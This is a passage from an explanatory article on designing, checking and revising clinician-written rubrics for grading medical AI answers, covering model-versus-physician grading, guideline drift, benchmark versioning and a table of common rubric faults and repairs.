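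These results contrast sharply with OpenAI's report that its grader matched physicians on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Williams and colleagues say the rubric's design is a likely reason. HealthBench's grader checks whether an answer meets one fairly specific criterion, whereas graders in the Rwandan study had to rate a broad quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also used a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest.

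The study is thus better evidence against broad rating scales than against model graders in general. Rubric authors can respond by finding out what local clinicians noticed and writing it into the rubric. For example, if an answer assumes that a patient can afford a private scan, a grader can check it against "does not assume that the patient can pay for private care" but would have to guess whether it violates "avoids demographic bias".

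Four of the five models gave ratings further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, although the difference was uncertain for one of them. Even the most expensive model cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so a team can have a model grade every answer as long as it spends part of the savings on having clinicians check the grades in each language.

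### Comparing scores with judgments made without the rubric

To look for missing criteria, a team needs physicians who haven't seen the rubric to rate or rank a set of answers as they would in practice. The team then compares their judgments with the rubric scores. The best-against-worst check is a smaller version of this, but the rubric's author is the judge.

Such ratings are useful only if the physicians are reasonably consistent. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be. Three specialists, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated the accuracy of 175 answers about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.852. The specialists were far more consistent than the three psychiatrists who rated mental health answers, probably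 because they shared a narrow field, rated only accuracy and had answers of very uneven quality.

Yan and colleagues measure how closely their rubric scores follow the average of two physicians' scores for each case. They do the same for scores that GPT-4.1 gives without a rubric. If those scores follow the physicians' average just as closely, the rubric adds little.

The cases where physicians' preferences conflict with rubric scores matter more than the overall correlation. If physicians strongly prefer an answer that scores lower on the rubric, someone should ask them why. They may name a danger that no criterion covers, or a minor criterion with too much weight. They may simply prefer a shorter answer, in which case the team has to decide whether brevity deserves points.

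Language models can do a cheaper version of this check. In the training study by Mahmoud and colleagues, model judges reversed their preference when they no longer had the rubric, a clear sign of a problem. But physicians and models can both overlook a wrong number in a long answer. A team can test for this by inserting a known error into a good answer and checking whether the score falls, as *When Rubrics Fail* did.

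### Revising the rubric when guidelines change

A criterion that is right when a physician writes it can be wrong a year later because clinical recommendations change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) used GPT-5 to compare older and newer versions of guidelines. GPT-5 identified 1,849 possible revisions, of which 1,709 passed a separate check that they were clinical changes, not just new wording. The revisions included changes to doses, thresholds and the groups of patients covered.

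Clinical guidelines change much faster for some diseases than for others. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of questions from the same older benchmark with the latest US cancer guidelines. The liver cancer guideline is updated about one to three times a year, and 92.2% of the questions on that disease still agreed with it. The guideline for the most common type of lung cancer is updated about four to six times a year, and only 43.8% of those questions still agreed with it.

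Outdated criteria can penalise better models. On the lung cancer questions, every model the researchers trained on newer knowledge scored below the original model. Anyone who trusted those scores would have concluded that the update made the models worse.

A single annual review would therefore be too slow for lung cancer and perhaps unnecessary for much of liver cancer. Reviewing each criterion whenever its source changes, and by a fixed date even if it hasn't, would be better. This is only practical if each criterion records its source and version. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* keeps such a record, but it has not yet been tested across successive versions of a guideline.

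*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that guidance also differs between countries. A change in a US guideline is therefore a reason for a Japanese team to check its criteria, but not necessarily to change them.

After a revision, the team should repeat the grader check for the new wording and regrade saved answers from earlier models. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the rubric. Each published score also needs a version number, because users don't all switch to a new version at once. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations with several versions. Anthropic's published scores looked much closer to results on version 1.0 than on version 1.2.

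A scheduled review should also check whether the rubric still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. *InclusionMed* plans to reassess its tests periodically for this reason. A criterion that every model now meets no longer helps rank them, but a team may want to keep it as a safety check.

### Faults, signs, checks and repairs

| Fault | Sign | Check that finds it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
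| Uniform | The same criteria appear in unrelated cases, and a polite but unsafe answer scores well | Best-against-worst test, with a second physician choosing the answers | Write criteria from the facts of the case, and keep shared ones only where they apply |
| Incomplete | A dangerous answer gets full marks, or an inserted error leaves the score unchanged | Ratings by physicians who haven't seen the rubric, and answers with known errors | Add the missing criterion, and look for the same gap in similar cases |
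| Badly weighted | Minor points make up for a serious error | Expert votes on what is essential, and trial scores for a safe and a dangerous answer | Change the weights, remove minor criteria, or flag the worst errors separately |
| Contradictory | No answer can earn full marks, or the same advice both gains and loses points | An attempt to write a full-marks answer, and a physician's review of the whole rubric | Choose one position, correct the sign, or state the limit that separates good advice from bad |
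| Locally wrong | Good local answers all miss the same criterion | Review by physicians who practise where the patients live | Replace the local details, and rewrite the criterion if its reasoning no longer holds |
| Out of date | Newer models lose points for following current advice | A review whenever a cited guideline changes, and on a fixed date | Revise the criterion, issue a new version and regrade saved answers |
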